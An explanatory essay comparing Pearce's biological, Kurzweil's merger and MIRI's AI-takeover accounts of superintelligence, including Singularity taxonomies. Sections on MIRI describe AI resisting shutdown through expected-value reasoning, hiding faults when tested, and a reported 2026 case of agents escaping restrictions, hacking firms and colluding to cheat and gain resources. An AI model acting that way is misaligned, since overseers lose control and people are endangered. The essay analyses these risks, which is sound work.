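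4. It can tell the important from the trivial. This is the difference between Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, and a person whose gift is calculating calendar dates. For Pearce, the ultimate measure of importance is pleasure and pain.
5. It can explore many kinds of consciousness and solve problems in them. They include dreams, psychedelic states, the experience of a creature that navigates by echoes, and states that no animal has ever had.
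6. It has the mathematical, linguistic and rule-following intelligence that IQ tests measure.

He then asks which of these abilities will benefit from the exponential growth of computer power. He answers "Number six, clearly", but finds the picture "murkier" for the other five. If he is right, Kurzweil's graph of computing prices tracks only one of the six ingredients of superintelligence. Pearce still considers that ingredient indispensable for science, curing ageing and programming AI.

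The list mixes what a mind can do with what it experiences. An observer can test for perspective-taking and good judgement through behaviour, so an unconscious machine might appear to have both. But binding, selfhood and the exploration of consciousness, as Pearce understands them, all require experience, so an unconscious machine would lack them whatever it achieved. Chalmers, who judges intelligence by behaviour alone, could still call that machine superintelligent. The disagreement is only about the word "superintelligent" unless Pearce can show that experience gives a mind abilities that a machine cannot match. He relies on the binding problem to show this.

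He wrote in 2026 that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, had left him "completely blindsided", and that he is now "very cautious" about setting limits to unconscious intelligence. He gives the example of chess. People with normal vision play better than someone who can see only one object at a time, so binding evidently helps, yet the program Stockfish beats them all without it. He is still confident that AI on classical computers will never have a unified mind, but a machine without one might outperform people at most practical tasks.

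### Why the plan includes happiness

Pearce wants to raise people's baseline mood as well as their intelligence. Feedback mechanisms in the brain tend to return mood to a set-point after good or bad news, which is known as the hedonic treadmill. He argues that natural selection favoured this tendency because discontented ancestors kept striving. He proposes raising the set-point genetically while preserving people's responses to events.

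Raising people's baseline mood need not make them indifferent, as a simple model shows. Let mood be m = b + r, where b is the baseline and r is the response to events. If one choice produces the response r₁ and another produces r₂, the resulting moods differ by r₁ − r₂, whatever the value of b. Raising b makes both outcomes feel better but leaves the reason for preferring one of them intact. Constant bliss would make r₁ and r₂ equal, so differences in mood could no longer guide the person's choices. This is why Pearce speaks of "gradients" of bliss.

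Pearce cares most about ending suffering, and would want to do so even if it did nothing for intelligence. But in his plan, ending suffering would also make it safe to research unfamiliar kinds of consciousness, the fifth of his criteria. Exploring them is dangerous for present-day humans, and the drugs they use for it are mostly illegal. If people had a high enough baseline of well-being, "bad trips" would be physiologically impossible. He advises people to leave psychedelic states alone until then.

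Pearce also thinks a happier species would be less likely to destroy itself. Some people find life so terrible that they would like it to end, and a few compassionate ones with expertise in biological weapons or AI might try to end it for everybody.

Nourbakhsh warned that the happiness programme could let people make themselves permanently happy even if the edited self was otherwise "mediocre and buggy". Pearce's gradients only partly solve this problem. Someone with a high baseline would still prefer a good memory to a bad one, but might not be troubled enough by a failing memory to investigate it. Pearce says that Jo Cameron thought her mood was normal, which suggests that people are poor judges of their own baseline. Biohackers would need independent tests of their abilities because they could not rely on how well they felt. Cameron's case also shows only that a human being can live with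 very little distress, and is no evidence that anyone can be superintelligent.

### Three claims that "biological" can cover

The strongest form of the biological account is that only organic minds can be superintelligent. Pearce comes closest to this view but stops short of it. He writes that nobody is entitled to claim that only an organic brain could have unified experience, since nonbiological quantum computers might have it centuries or millennia from now. In 2026 he still said he didn't know. In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, a set of slides from 2024, he also rejects the charge of "substrate chauvinism", or prejudice in favour of one material. He says a classical computer made of carbon would be as unconscious as one made of silicon, because the problem is how such computers work. So he claims that organic minds are the only candidates for full-spectrum superintelligence for a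 long time to come.

People can also believe that biology is a workable route to superintelligence without holding any view about consciousness. Vinge and Chalmers both accept that it is workable, though Chalmers expects other methods to go further, and Bostrom counts biological enhancement as one way to become posthuman. The introduction Pearce co-wrote for the volume edited by Eden and colleagues uses "biointelligence explosion" more loosely, for any process in which enhanced humans give rise to posthumans. It names Pearce as someone who expects posthumans to keep a biological core and cites other writers who expect computer copies of brains.

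Others think that biology should come first, whatever machines may eventually be able to do. Yudkowsky has argued for halting the development of superintelligent AI and using the time to make some people much more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, supports genetic enhancement partly because more intelligent people might deal better with the dangers of AI. Neither argument depends on Pearce's philosophy of mind, because a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, and more intelligent people might be useful even if they never explored a new state of consciousness.

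Pearce shares their sense of urgency about enhancement, but because he considers unmodified human nature, with its inherited tendency to violence, a bigger threat than rogue software. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, a manifesto dated July 2026, he calls for all prospective parents to have access to embryo screening and editing. Unlike Yudkowsky, he does not want AI development to stop while people catch up. In his plan, people use AI to enhance themselves and better AI produces better edits, so a halt would slow human enhancement as well.

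### Pearce's position since 2024

The AI in Pearce's plan has become much more powerful. In 2012 he described narrow programs that helped biohackers, though he already expected chips to bring some superhuman digital abilities into the brain. In his 2024 slides, he describes full-spectrum superintelligence as the sum of unconscious artificial superintelligence, neurochips and genetically rewritten biological minds. This brings him close to Kurzweil, since much of the enhanced person's reasoning would take place on chips. The remaining difference is that Kurzweil thinks the artificial part can share in the person's consciousness, and Pearce thinks it cannot.

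The 2026 manifesto says that people with neurochips will be able to do everything that unconscious AI can do, "and vastly more". That could be true of a person and a chip together, but the person wouldn't necessarily help with every task. If a person has to understand and approve each step, the combination may be slower than the AI alone.

Pearce used to expect the abolition of suffering to take hundreds of years, but he now thinks that AI could make it technically possible this century. The manifesto extends this hope to superintelligence and very long lives. He remains pessimistic about whether it will happen so soon, because he expects political resistance and fears a catastrophic war. He also does not claim that the science is ready. He welcomed a June 2026 Nature News report on the first precise editing of human embryos, which described the technique as far from ready for clinical use.

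The manifesto is blunter than Kurzweil about personal survival. Pearce says that becoming superintelligent would transform a person "out of all recognition". He has assured cautious audiences that enhanced people could keep their values and relationships, but he dismisses these assurances as "just verbiage". So keeping an organic brain does not guarantee that the original person survives, and Pearce does not think this matters. But Kurzweil needs the person to survive the merger, because he offers it as a way for people alive today to go on living.

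Pearce's newer plan also depends on AI that is already superhuman at formal reasoning to help design changes to the brains of the people who are supposed to control it. He expects the AI to remain a tool because he believes a digital computer has no self or mind to improve. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, he briefly considers that he might be wrong, and suggests that people could then use their editing tools to help manage a hostile AI. They would have to finish enhancing themselves before the AI became too capable to manage.

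## MIRI's account: a self-improving machine leaves humanity behind

MIRI thinks a machine could escape human control without having a self, which Pearce says machines lack. In its view, a program becomes dangerous when it is good enough at choosing actions that bring about some result. Yudkowsky has expected such programs since the 1990s, and at first he looked forward to them.

### From hope to alarm

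In 1996, at seventeen, Yudkowsky wrote the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He hoped that greater-than-human intelligence would end disease, poverty and death, and wanted people to create it as soon as they could. In blog posts from 2008, he explained that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. On that assumption, waiting would only let more people die.

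The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, set out to build such a mind. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes its mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. At first, though, safety was a precaution in case there was no objective morality for the machine to discover. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to design a machine whose goals would stay good for people while it rewrote itself, and over the next two years the precaution became the main plan. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

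Yudkowsky illustrates why the first machine's goals matter so much with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. A mind that could edit itself precisely would reject changes to its goals for the same reason. Its later versions would therefore inherit its original goals, and greater intelligence would not correct goals that were badly chosen. Yudkowsky proposed basing those goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He also began work on a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself, including the part that does the modifying.

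During these years the institute was close to Kurzweil, who served as one of its directors from 2007 to 2010. His Singularity University bought the brand of the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2012, according to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. The institute became MIRI the following year. By 2016, when the journalist John Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "singularity" because he thought it had too many incompatible meanings. He also told Horgan that it was false to say people were heading for wonderful times by default.

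Yudkowsky did not yet put his hopes in governments. He told Horgan that he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. If he ruled the world, he said, he would pay researchers to work on an island, where they could study the problem without publishing results that brought the danger closer. A few years later, he gave up hope that a technical solution would arrive in time. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced on April Fool's Day 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are safe for people, and was not even going to try very hard.

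The following year, in Time magazine, he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. MIRI likewise shifted most of its effort to persuading the public and policymakers. By the end of 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff. MIRI reported that several members of the US Congress had told it that Yudkowsky and Soares's new book had influenced their thinking.

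### The advantages of being software

The institute's early writings describe a "seed AI", a program that people would write by hand so that it could understand and improve its own code. With human help at the start, a seed AI would need enough programming skill to make itself a better programmer, but it would not have to match a person at everything.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, and Anna Salamon explained why such a machine would not stop at the human level in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), their chapter in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues. They thought there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They wrote about the danger of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but also about controlling one, which they said could benefit humanity enormously.

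Their simplest argument is that an AI can be copied. A human expert takes decades to educate, and nobody can duplicate one. A program can be as hard to create, but its owners can then run it on every suitable computer they have. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips to train an AI that can do research, and each copy needs ten chips to run. On the day training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies. If the copies share a goal, they can also cooperate without the bargaining and mistrust that slow human organisations.

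Software can also run faster than brains. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This ratio does not translate directly into speed of thought, because a program may need far more switching events than a brain does for each step. If it did, a machine would do a year's thinking in about three seconds. A fast-thinking scientist would also still have to wait for experiments. Even so, language models already write prose and code far faster than people.

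Kurzweil and Pearce both have to overcome the limit that skull size places on the brain. MIRI notes that the skull is small partly because a wider birth canal would make it harder for women to walk. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Yudkowsky adds that human intelligence is probably close to the minimum needed to build a computer, since if a less intelligent species could have built one, this discussion would be taking place at that level of intelligence. He sees no reason why human intelligence should also be close to the maximum possible.

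MIRI's best example of a machine passing the human level quickly is Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero. In three days it went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human, without studying human games. This is good evidence that the human level is not a natural stopping point. It is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement, because DeepMind's engineers designed the training method and the program did not change it. The program could also learn by playing itself millions of times because every game of Go has a clear winner, while much of science offers no such quick and certain feedback.

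Good's loop would begin once copies of a program could do AI research and so build a better successor. Yudkowsky accepts that the loop might slow to a halt if the gains shrink from one round to the next, a possibility he has debated at length with the economist Robin Hanson.

### Why machines should come before enhanced brains

This would matter little if enhanced people became superintelligent first. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (drafted in 2006 and published in 2008), Yudkowsky argues that they will not. The brain did not evolve to be easy to upgrade. Its parts evolved to work with one another, nobody has a manual for it, and it has to keep working while someone changes it. Even a small improvement therefore takes years of research and trials, whereas software is easy to edit and test, as Pearce grants.

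He made the same point to Horgan about Kurzweil's merger. A century after the first cars, engineers were only beginning to be able to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and a car would still be faster. Engineers who combine an animal with a machine have to solve the machine's problems and also the problem of attaching it to the animal. Building a machine from scratch avoids the second problem.

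The side effect in Pearce's own example, the "Doogie mice", supports this argument, as do events since 2008. By 2025, AI agents could do software work that takes a programmer hours, whereas no implant or gene edit has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. The argument is only about which will come first, and several MIRI authors want people to enhance human intelligence while governments hold AI back.

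Yudkowsky's comparison relied on software being easy to understand as well as easy to change. Modern AI is easy to change but, for the most part, not easy to understand.

### From seed AI to trained networks

In its early years, the institute expected programmers to know what each part of a seed AI was for. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* tried to specify the parts a general intelligence needs. He no longer thinks its theory is useful for building AI, though he considers it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

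Companies now create AI by deep learning. They start with a network of billions of numbers, give it an enormous amount of text and other data, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers repeatedly until the network performs well. Engineers write this procedure, but they do not write the skills the network acquires. They can read every number and still not know what the network will do in a new situation. In its September briefing, MIRI (2024) accused AI companies of "aggressively scaling up systems they don’t understand".

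This makes MIRI's original plan much harder to carry out. Yudkowsky had hoped to write a machine's goals into it and prove that they would survive self-modification. A developer who trains a network can reward good behaviour but cannot directly check whether the network has the intended goal or another goal that produces the same behaviour in training.

Deep learning also weakens the Gandhi argument, which applies to minds that can modify themselves precisely. A trained AI may understand its own numbers no better than its makers do. If it trains a successor, it could fail to pass on its goals, just as its makers might have failed with it. An AI that saw this risk might have a reason to slow its self-improvement until it had solved the alignment problem for itself. The delay would not necessarily help people, because the AI would be trying to preserve its own goals.

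The self-improvement loop has become less important to MIRI's case. In 2016 Yudkowsky said that the only technological threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software became capable of strong self-improvement. He now allows that ordinary progress led by people could reach superintelligence without the loop. If companies keep adding chips and finding better training methods, they may eventually build something that can defeat them. *The Problem* presents the loop as one of several reasons to expect AI to pass the human level. Someone who rejects a sudden explosion and accepts Kurzweil's steadier growth therefore still has to answer MIRI's warning.

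### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. They mean the title literally, but only for a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. They do not argue that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

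MIRI says that AI companies grow their systems rather than craft them, so nobody chooses what those systems want. By "want" MIRI means steering persistently towards some result, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. Companies train AI to succeed at long and difficult tasks, and a system that works around obstacles succeeds more often than one that gives up. Training therefore tends to produce systems that behave as if they wanted things.

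The book then argues that these wants will not match what the trainers intended, and its main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. Humans came to want the sweet taste itself, and once they had the technology, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. A superintelligence would have far more technology, and so could satisfy its wants in far more ways that its makers never foresaw.

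The analogy shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often this happens, because evolution is a single case and differs from training in important ways. Developers can choose the training examples, test a model before releasing it and train it again when they dislike the result. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that helps AI developers automate work, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. MIRI answers that developers can correct only the faults they notice, and that an AI that understood it was being tested would have a reason to hide its faults.

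Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would get only one serious attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could learn from the failure. Safety methods would have to work the first time on a machine more capable than any they had been tested on.

### From loss of control to extinction

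Whatever an AI's goal, it will usually be easier to achieve with more money, energy and computing power, and harder if people switch the AI off. Suppose an agent places a value V on finishing its task and expects people to switch it off first with probability s, so its expected value is (1 − s)V. If resisting would lower that probability to t but sacrifice value c, resisting is worthwhile whenever (s − t)V > c. The same inequality applies to any task, whether curing cancer or counting grains of sand.

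The cost c includes the risk of getting caught. A weak agent would probably fail, so it does better by cooperating, and its good behaviour reveals little about what a stronger agent would do. An agent that wanted people to be able to switch it off would be an exception. MIRI researchers and colleagues tried to specify one in *Corrigibility* (2015), but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

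Some events of 2026 fit this reasoning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents cooperated, without being asked, to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. But the independent evaluator METR, which investigated the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. The incidents show that agents will seek resources and evade control to do well at a task, but not that these agents had any ambition beyond it.

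Losing control to a machine would not by itself kill anyone. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, and some still live in forests. MIRI expects humans to fare worse, partly because they could remain a threat to a superintelligence. Even if they could not fight it, they might build a second one with different goals. Once robots could do all the work, people would also have no economic value to the machine but would still occupy land and use energy.

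People could also die as a side effect of industrial growth. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a machine economy doubled this energy use every year, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in under thirteen years, which would warm the planet by nearly 50 °C. Machines that did not hate anyone could still cause this if they were indifferent to the temperature at which people can live. At 3 percent growth a year, the same process would take almost three centuries.

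An AI that cared about people even slightly could spare them with little sacrifice. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could build in space might leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77, and that Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. The comparison shows that wealth does not create generosity, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing would have no concern for people at all. For that claim, MIRI relies on its argument that training rarely produces the intended goals.

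### The objection from physical limits

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that superintelligence is possible and could have goals that people did not intend. He complains that predictions of extinction contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He mainly criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who do not work for MIRI. In one of its endings, an AI kills everyone by 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

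Kaveh argues that intelligence cannot remove physical bottlenecks. Building a machine civilisation means moving huge amounts of material around the world, which takes a long time however clever the planner is. An attack that killed nearly everyone would require preparations in many places, and someone would probably notice. He thinks writers on AI safety treat the world as a chessboard, where the better player always wins and nobody needs to know the winning moves to predict the result. But in chess, unlike in the real world, both sides see every piece and no move takes years.

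MIRI can reply that an AI need not hurry or do the building alone. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate their argument, an AI called Sable works through people, who keep the economy running until machines can replace them. A recent MIRI memo argues that a company or government could not simply shut down a rogue agent, because agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. Companies also have commercial reasons to give AI control of more factories and laboratories, so the AI might not have to prepare in secret.

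The reply works well against the claim that physical limits rule out extinction altogether. If machines can eventually run mines, power stations and chip factories, slow construction only postpones the danger. The reply is weaker against Kaveh's claim about this decade, because nobody has shown that robots could replace human workers throughout those supply chains by 2030. A long delay would also give people more chances to discover what the AI was doing, which matters because MIRI's argument that developers get only one attempt depends on the AI hiding its aims until it can win.

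### MIRI's position in 2026

Soares nevertheless expects the danger to arrive soon. In an October 2026 interview, reported in Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026), he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 50 percent, though he said this outcome was not inevitable. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as he argues in his book, his estimate implies that someone will probably build it within ten years. Governments could lower the risk by making sure that nobody builds it.

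Nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a probability. MIRI quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. He suggested 10 percent over twenty years as a reasonable number to give governments, but said on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent.

Soares wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI but allow narrower uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. This might permit the genome-predicting program that Pearce hopes for, provided it could do nothing else. MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) followed in May. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and inspectors would track the specialised chips. The draft would also ban research that brings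 superintelligence closer.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say in the July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that these measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective. If developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, inspectors would find it much harder to catch them.

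## How transhumanist and AI-safety writers have compared the three

The three accounts developed in the same mailing lists, conferences and books, and people there have been trying to distinguish them since at least 1998 but have never agreed on how. Kurzweil is the hardest to place. Some writers group him with people who want to enhance human beings, and others with people who expect machines to take over.

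### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, who later debated Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, collected comments on Vinge's singularity from thirteen people. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max More, a founder of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. Neither Kurzweil nor Pearce took part.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his view to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will be harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim depends on what the superhuman mind is made of, but in a post to the Extropians' mailing list that September, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood. He gave the best odds to a very sudden takeoff in a system spread over many small computers. The second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because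 programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Linking people with computers came third, tied with the gradual growth of a global superorganism of humans and machines. He did not rank biology, one of the four routes to superhuman intelligence he had listed in 1993.

Bostrom pointed out that people were using "singularity" for three separate claims: that change will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that nobody can predict what follows. He doubted the third, arguing that people will either build the superintelligence or become it, so they should be able to influence its values, which will largely determine what the world looks like. He accepted that a superintelligence could in principle want only to turn matter into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that. He thought a superintelligence would have unintended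 values only if someone made a serious mistake, whereas MIRI now expects unintended values by default.

More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything much cleverer, and he thought society would slow the change anyway. He considered a closer integration of people and machines most likely, a view close to Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky, who was still hopeful at the time, expected two stages. Enhanced minds would first speed up history for up to a generation, and then a self-improving AI would transform itself, perhaps in a fraction of a second. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. Vinge was attracted to this view, but he warned that many successful ideologies had also presented their goal as both good and inevitable, whether or not their claims were true.

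Vinge also described how he might turn out to be wrong. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H, so E = a log H, where a is a constant. Each doubling of H then adds the same amount, a log 2, to E. A millionfold gain in hardware is about twenty doublings, so it would bring only twenty equal steps of improvement. Vinge did not claim that this rule was true, but if anything like it holds, the exponential growth in computing power that Kurzweil graphs would produce only linear gains in what computers can do.

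Hanson had wanted the group to examine one definite idea, but he eventually gave up. He complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to clear up the confusion in a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools". He gave each school a modest core claim and a bolder one.

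| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds cleverer than any human will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being equally clever | Vinge |
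| Intelligence explosion | Improved minds can improve the technology that improves minds | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and progress speeds up from the pace of neurons to that of transistors | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, it will improve intelligence sooner. Improved minds will then speed up technology further, leading to a world unlike any before it.

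The schools' strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. The intelligence-explosion school expects progress to depart from Moore's law long before then, and the event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what those computers will do. Yudkowsky was therefore annoyed when people mixed the schools into what he called "Singularity paste".

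The conflict between an event horizon and an intelligence explosion is milder, because one can predict what a superior mind will achieve without predicting how. Yudkowsky later explained this with chess in his chapter of the 2012 volume edited by Eden and colleagues. He can predict that he will lose to a stronger player even though he cannot predict that player's moves. MIRI needs this distinction because it predicts that a superintelligence would defeat humanity but does not claim to know exactly how.

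Yudkowsky gave biology no school of its own because he was classifying claims about how change happens, and these can apply to any kind of mind. His example of the loop behind an intelligence explosion is a merger, in which people with brain-computer interfaces use their extra intelligence to design better ones. Pearce's biohackers also fit the core claim, but not the strong claim, because people who edit their genes still think at the speed of neurons. Pearce can therefore accept Good's argument while rejecting MIRI's timetable.

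Kurzweil fits more than one school. He uses smooth curves to predict when new technologies will arrive, but he also uses "singularity" to mean a change too large for present minds to understand, which is Vinge's idea. The three schools nevertheless became a standard way to introduce the subject. *FAI FAQ draft*, a proposed guide to making AI friendly, explains "singularity" using the same three meanings.

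Members of all three schools met at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute first held at Stanford University in 2006. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More all spoke there, and Yudkowsky presented his three schools at the 2007 meeting. The differences between them were still not obvious to outsiders. When Horgan first interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and by Horgan's account the interview went badly.

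### Sandberg's nine meanings and one equation

Yudkowsky's list was short, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term. Anders Sandberg was then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In addition to the three that Yudkowsky had described, "singularity" could mean any of these:

- technology that helps to improve technology
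- the arrival of superintelligence by whatever means
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humans
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the moment when growth begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible

Sandberg then compared mathematical models of growth, one of which shows how Kurzweil and Yudkowsky could be disagreeing about the value of a single number, φ. In this model, the amount of knowledge or technology, X, grows at the rate dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If X starts at 1 and g is 0.05 a year, then after forty years X reaches 4 when φ is 0.5 and about 7.4 when φ is 1, which gives exponential growth. When φ is 1.5, X becomes infinite at forty years.

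The simplest form of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns sets φ at 1. A self-improving AI that gains more from each round of improvement than from the last would have a φ above 1. Some economists reject values above 1 because they imply infinite growth, which is impossible in reality. Sandberg replies that such a model might still describe growth accurately for a while, until a limit the model omits takes effect. He concludes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

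If the dispute is about φ, evidence could in principle settle it, and Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's views are closer than their schools' positions. Sandberg also formalised Yudkowsky's idea that AI could seem to make little progress until it suddenly passed the human level, and noted that this is essentially the same point as Kurzweil's complaint that people fail to notice exponential growth. But φ has no bearing on what the resulting minds would want, which is MIRI's main concern.

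In his models, Sandberg also distinguishes minds that can be copied from those that cannot. He says that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once skilled minds can be copied, as they could be with either AI or brain emulation. By this test, an uploaded person has more in common with MIRI's software than with Pearce's biohackers, who could share a useful gene but could not copy a trained scientist.

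### Kurzweil on both sides of one book

Pearce wrote the introduction to the 2012 volume with three of its four editors, Amnon Eden, Eric Steinhart and James Moor. They use a simpler division, between two "very different scenarios". In one, software minds improve themselves until they far surpass people. In the other, for which they cite Kurzweil's 2005 book, people enhance themselves until a posthuman race emerges. The volume follows the same division. Its first two parts cover artificial superintelligence and its dangers, the third covers posthumans, and the last presents sceptics' views.

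Pearce's own chapter instead groups Kurzweil with Yudkowsky as someone who expects self-improving AI to make human programmers redundant. Pearce then contrasts genetically rewritten descendants of humans with nonbiological superintelligence. The nonbiological kind might be "a Kurzweilian ecosystem" of many minds or a singleton, a single AI with no effective rival. He attributes the singleton idea to Yudkowsky's institute.

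Pearce put his name to both classifications in the same book, and they are compatible because they answer different questions. The introduction sorts the scenarios by who becomes superintelligent, and Kurzweil's answer is that people do. Pearce's chapter sorts them by what the superintelligent mind runs on, and Kurzweil's answer is mostly computers. Taken together, the two questions allow four combinations:

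| | Mostly biological | Mostly computers |
|---|---|---|
| **People become superintelligent** | Pearce | Kurzweil |
| **People build a new mind** | An AI made of living neurons | MIRI |

None of the three accounts predicts an AI made of living neurons, though Yudkowsky mentioned one in 1998 as a fallback in case ordinary computers could not think.

Uploads are just as hard to classify. The introduction counts them among the posthumans, and Randal Koene's chapter on brain emulation appears in the same part as Pearce's. But Muehlhauser and Salamon, in MIRI's contribution, treat an emulated brain as one kind of AI, because it would be a machine with human abilities. The same upload would therefore be an enhanced person in one chapter and an AI in another. Calling it a person would not make it safe, since Koene accepts that emulated minds might come to hold values that people find alien, though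 he hopes their origin in human brains will preserve much of what people care about.

Pearce said his own division between biological and artificial intelligence might be a "false dichotomy", because enhanced people would carry chips that gave them the abilities of AI. By 2020 he had replaced it with his three labels: co-evolution, fusion and replacement. These sort the accounts by what happens to human minds, so they separate Kurzweil from MIRI even though both expect the most powerful thinking to take place on computers.

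Pearce applies "replacement" to both MIRI's scenario and a forecast by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicts that machines will defeat humans in a "gigadeath" war later this century. The danger in MIRI's scenario is quite different, because the machines might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Pearce also says that MIRI's forecast combines Moore's law with self-improving software. But in 2012, MIRI's Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to assume that Moore's law would continue, that progress would be exponential, or even that it would speed up. They expected an intelligence explosion because many different paths could lead to one, just as evolution reached eyes by many paths. The volume's introduction similarly attributes an argument from accelerating technology to advocates of the singularity in general, although the argument is Kurzweil's and MIRI's case does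 not need it.

### Ranking the routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared five routes to superintelligence by how far each could go and how soon: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI was the most likely to arrive first, with emulation as the main alternative. He thought biological enhancement could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, and that the smarter scientists it produced would speed up work on the other routes. He considered brain-computer interfaces an unlikely source of superintelligence, partly because surgery is risky and healthy people can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body.

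This ranking splits what Pearce calls fusion in two, with uploading near the top and implants near the bottom. Kurzweil's route starts with implants, but the ranking is less damaging to him than it looks, because he expects human-level AI to come first and is counting on it to help design them. His real disagreement with Bostrom is over whether people could still rely on such an AI to serve them.

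The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner sorts by material, as Pearce did in 2012. In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2022), he contrasts a carbon-based transhumanism, which would enhance living bodies through gene technologies and other means, with a silicon-based transhumanism, which would upload minds. He prefers the carbon-based kind. The contrast puts Pearce and Kurzweil on opposite sides and leaves no obvious place for MIRI, because the software MIRI describes would kill everyone rather than enhance them.

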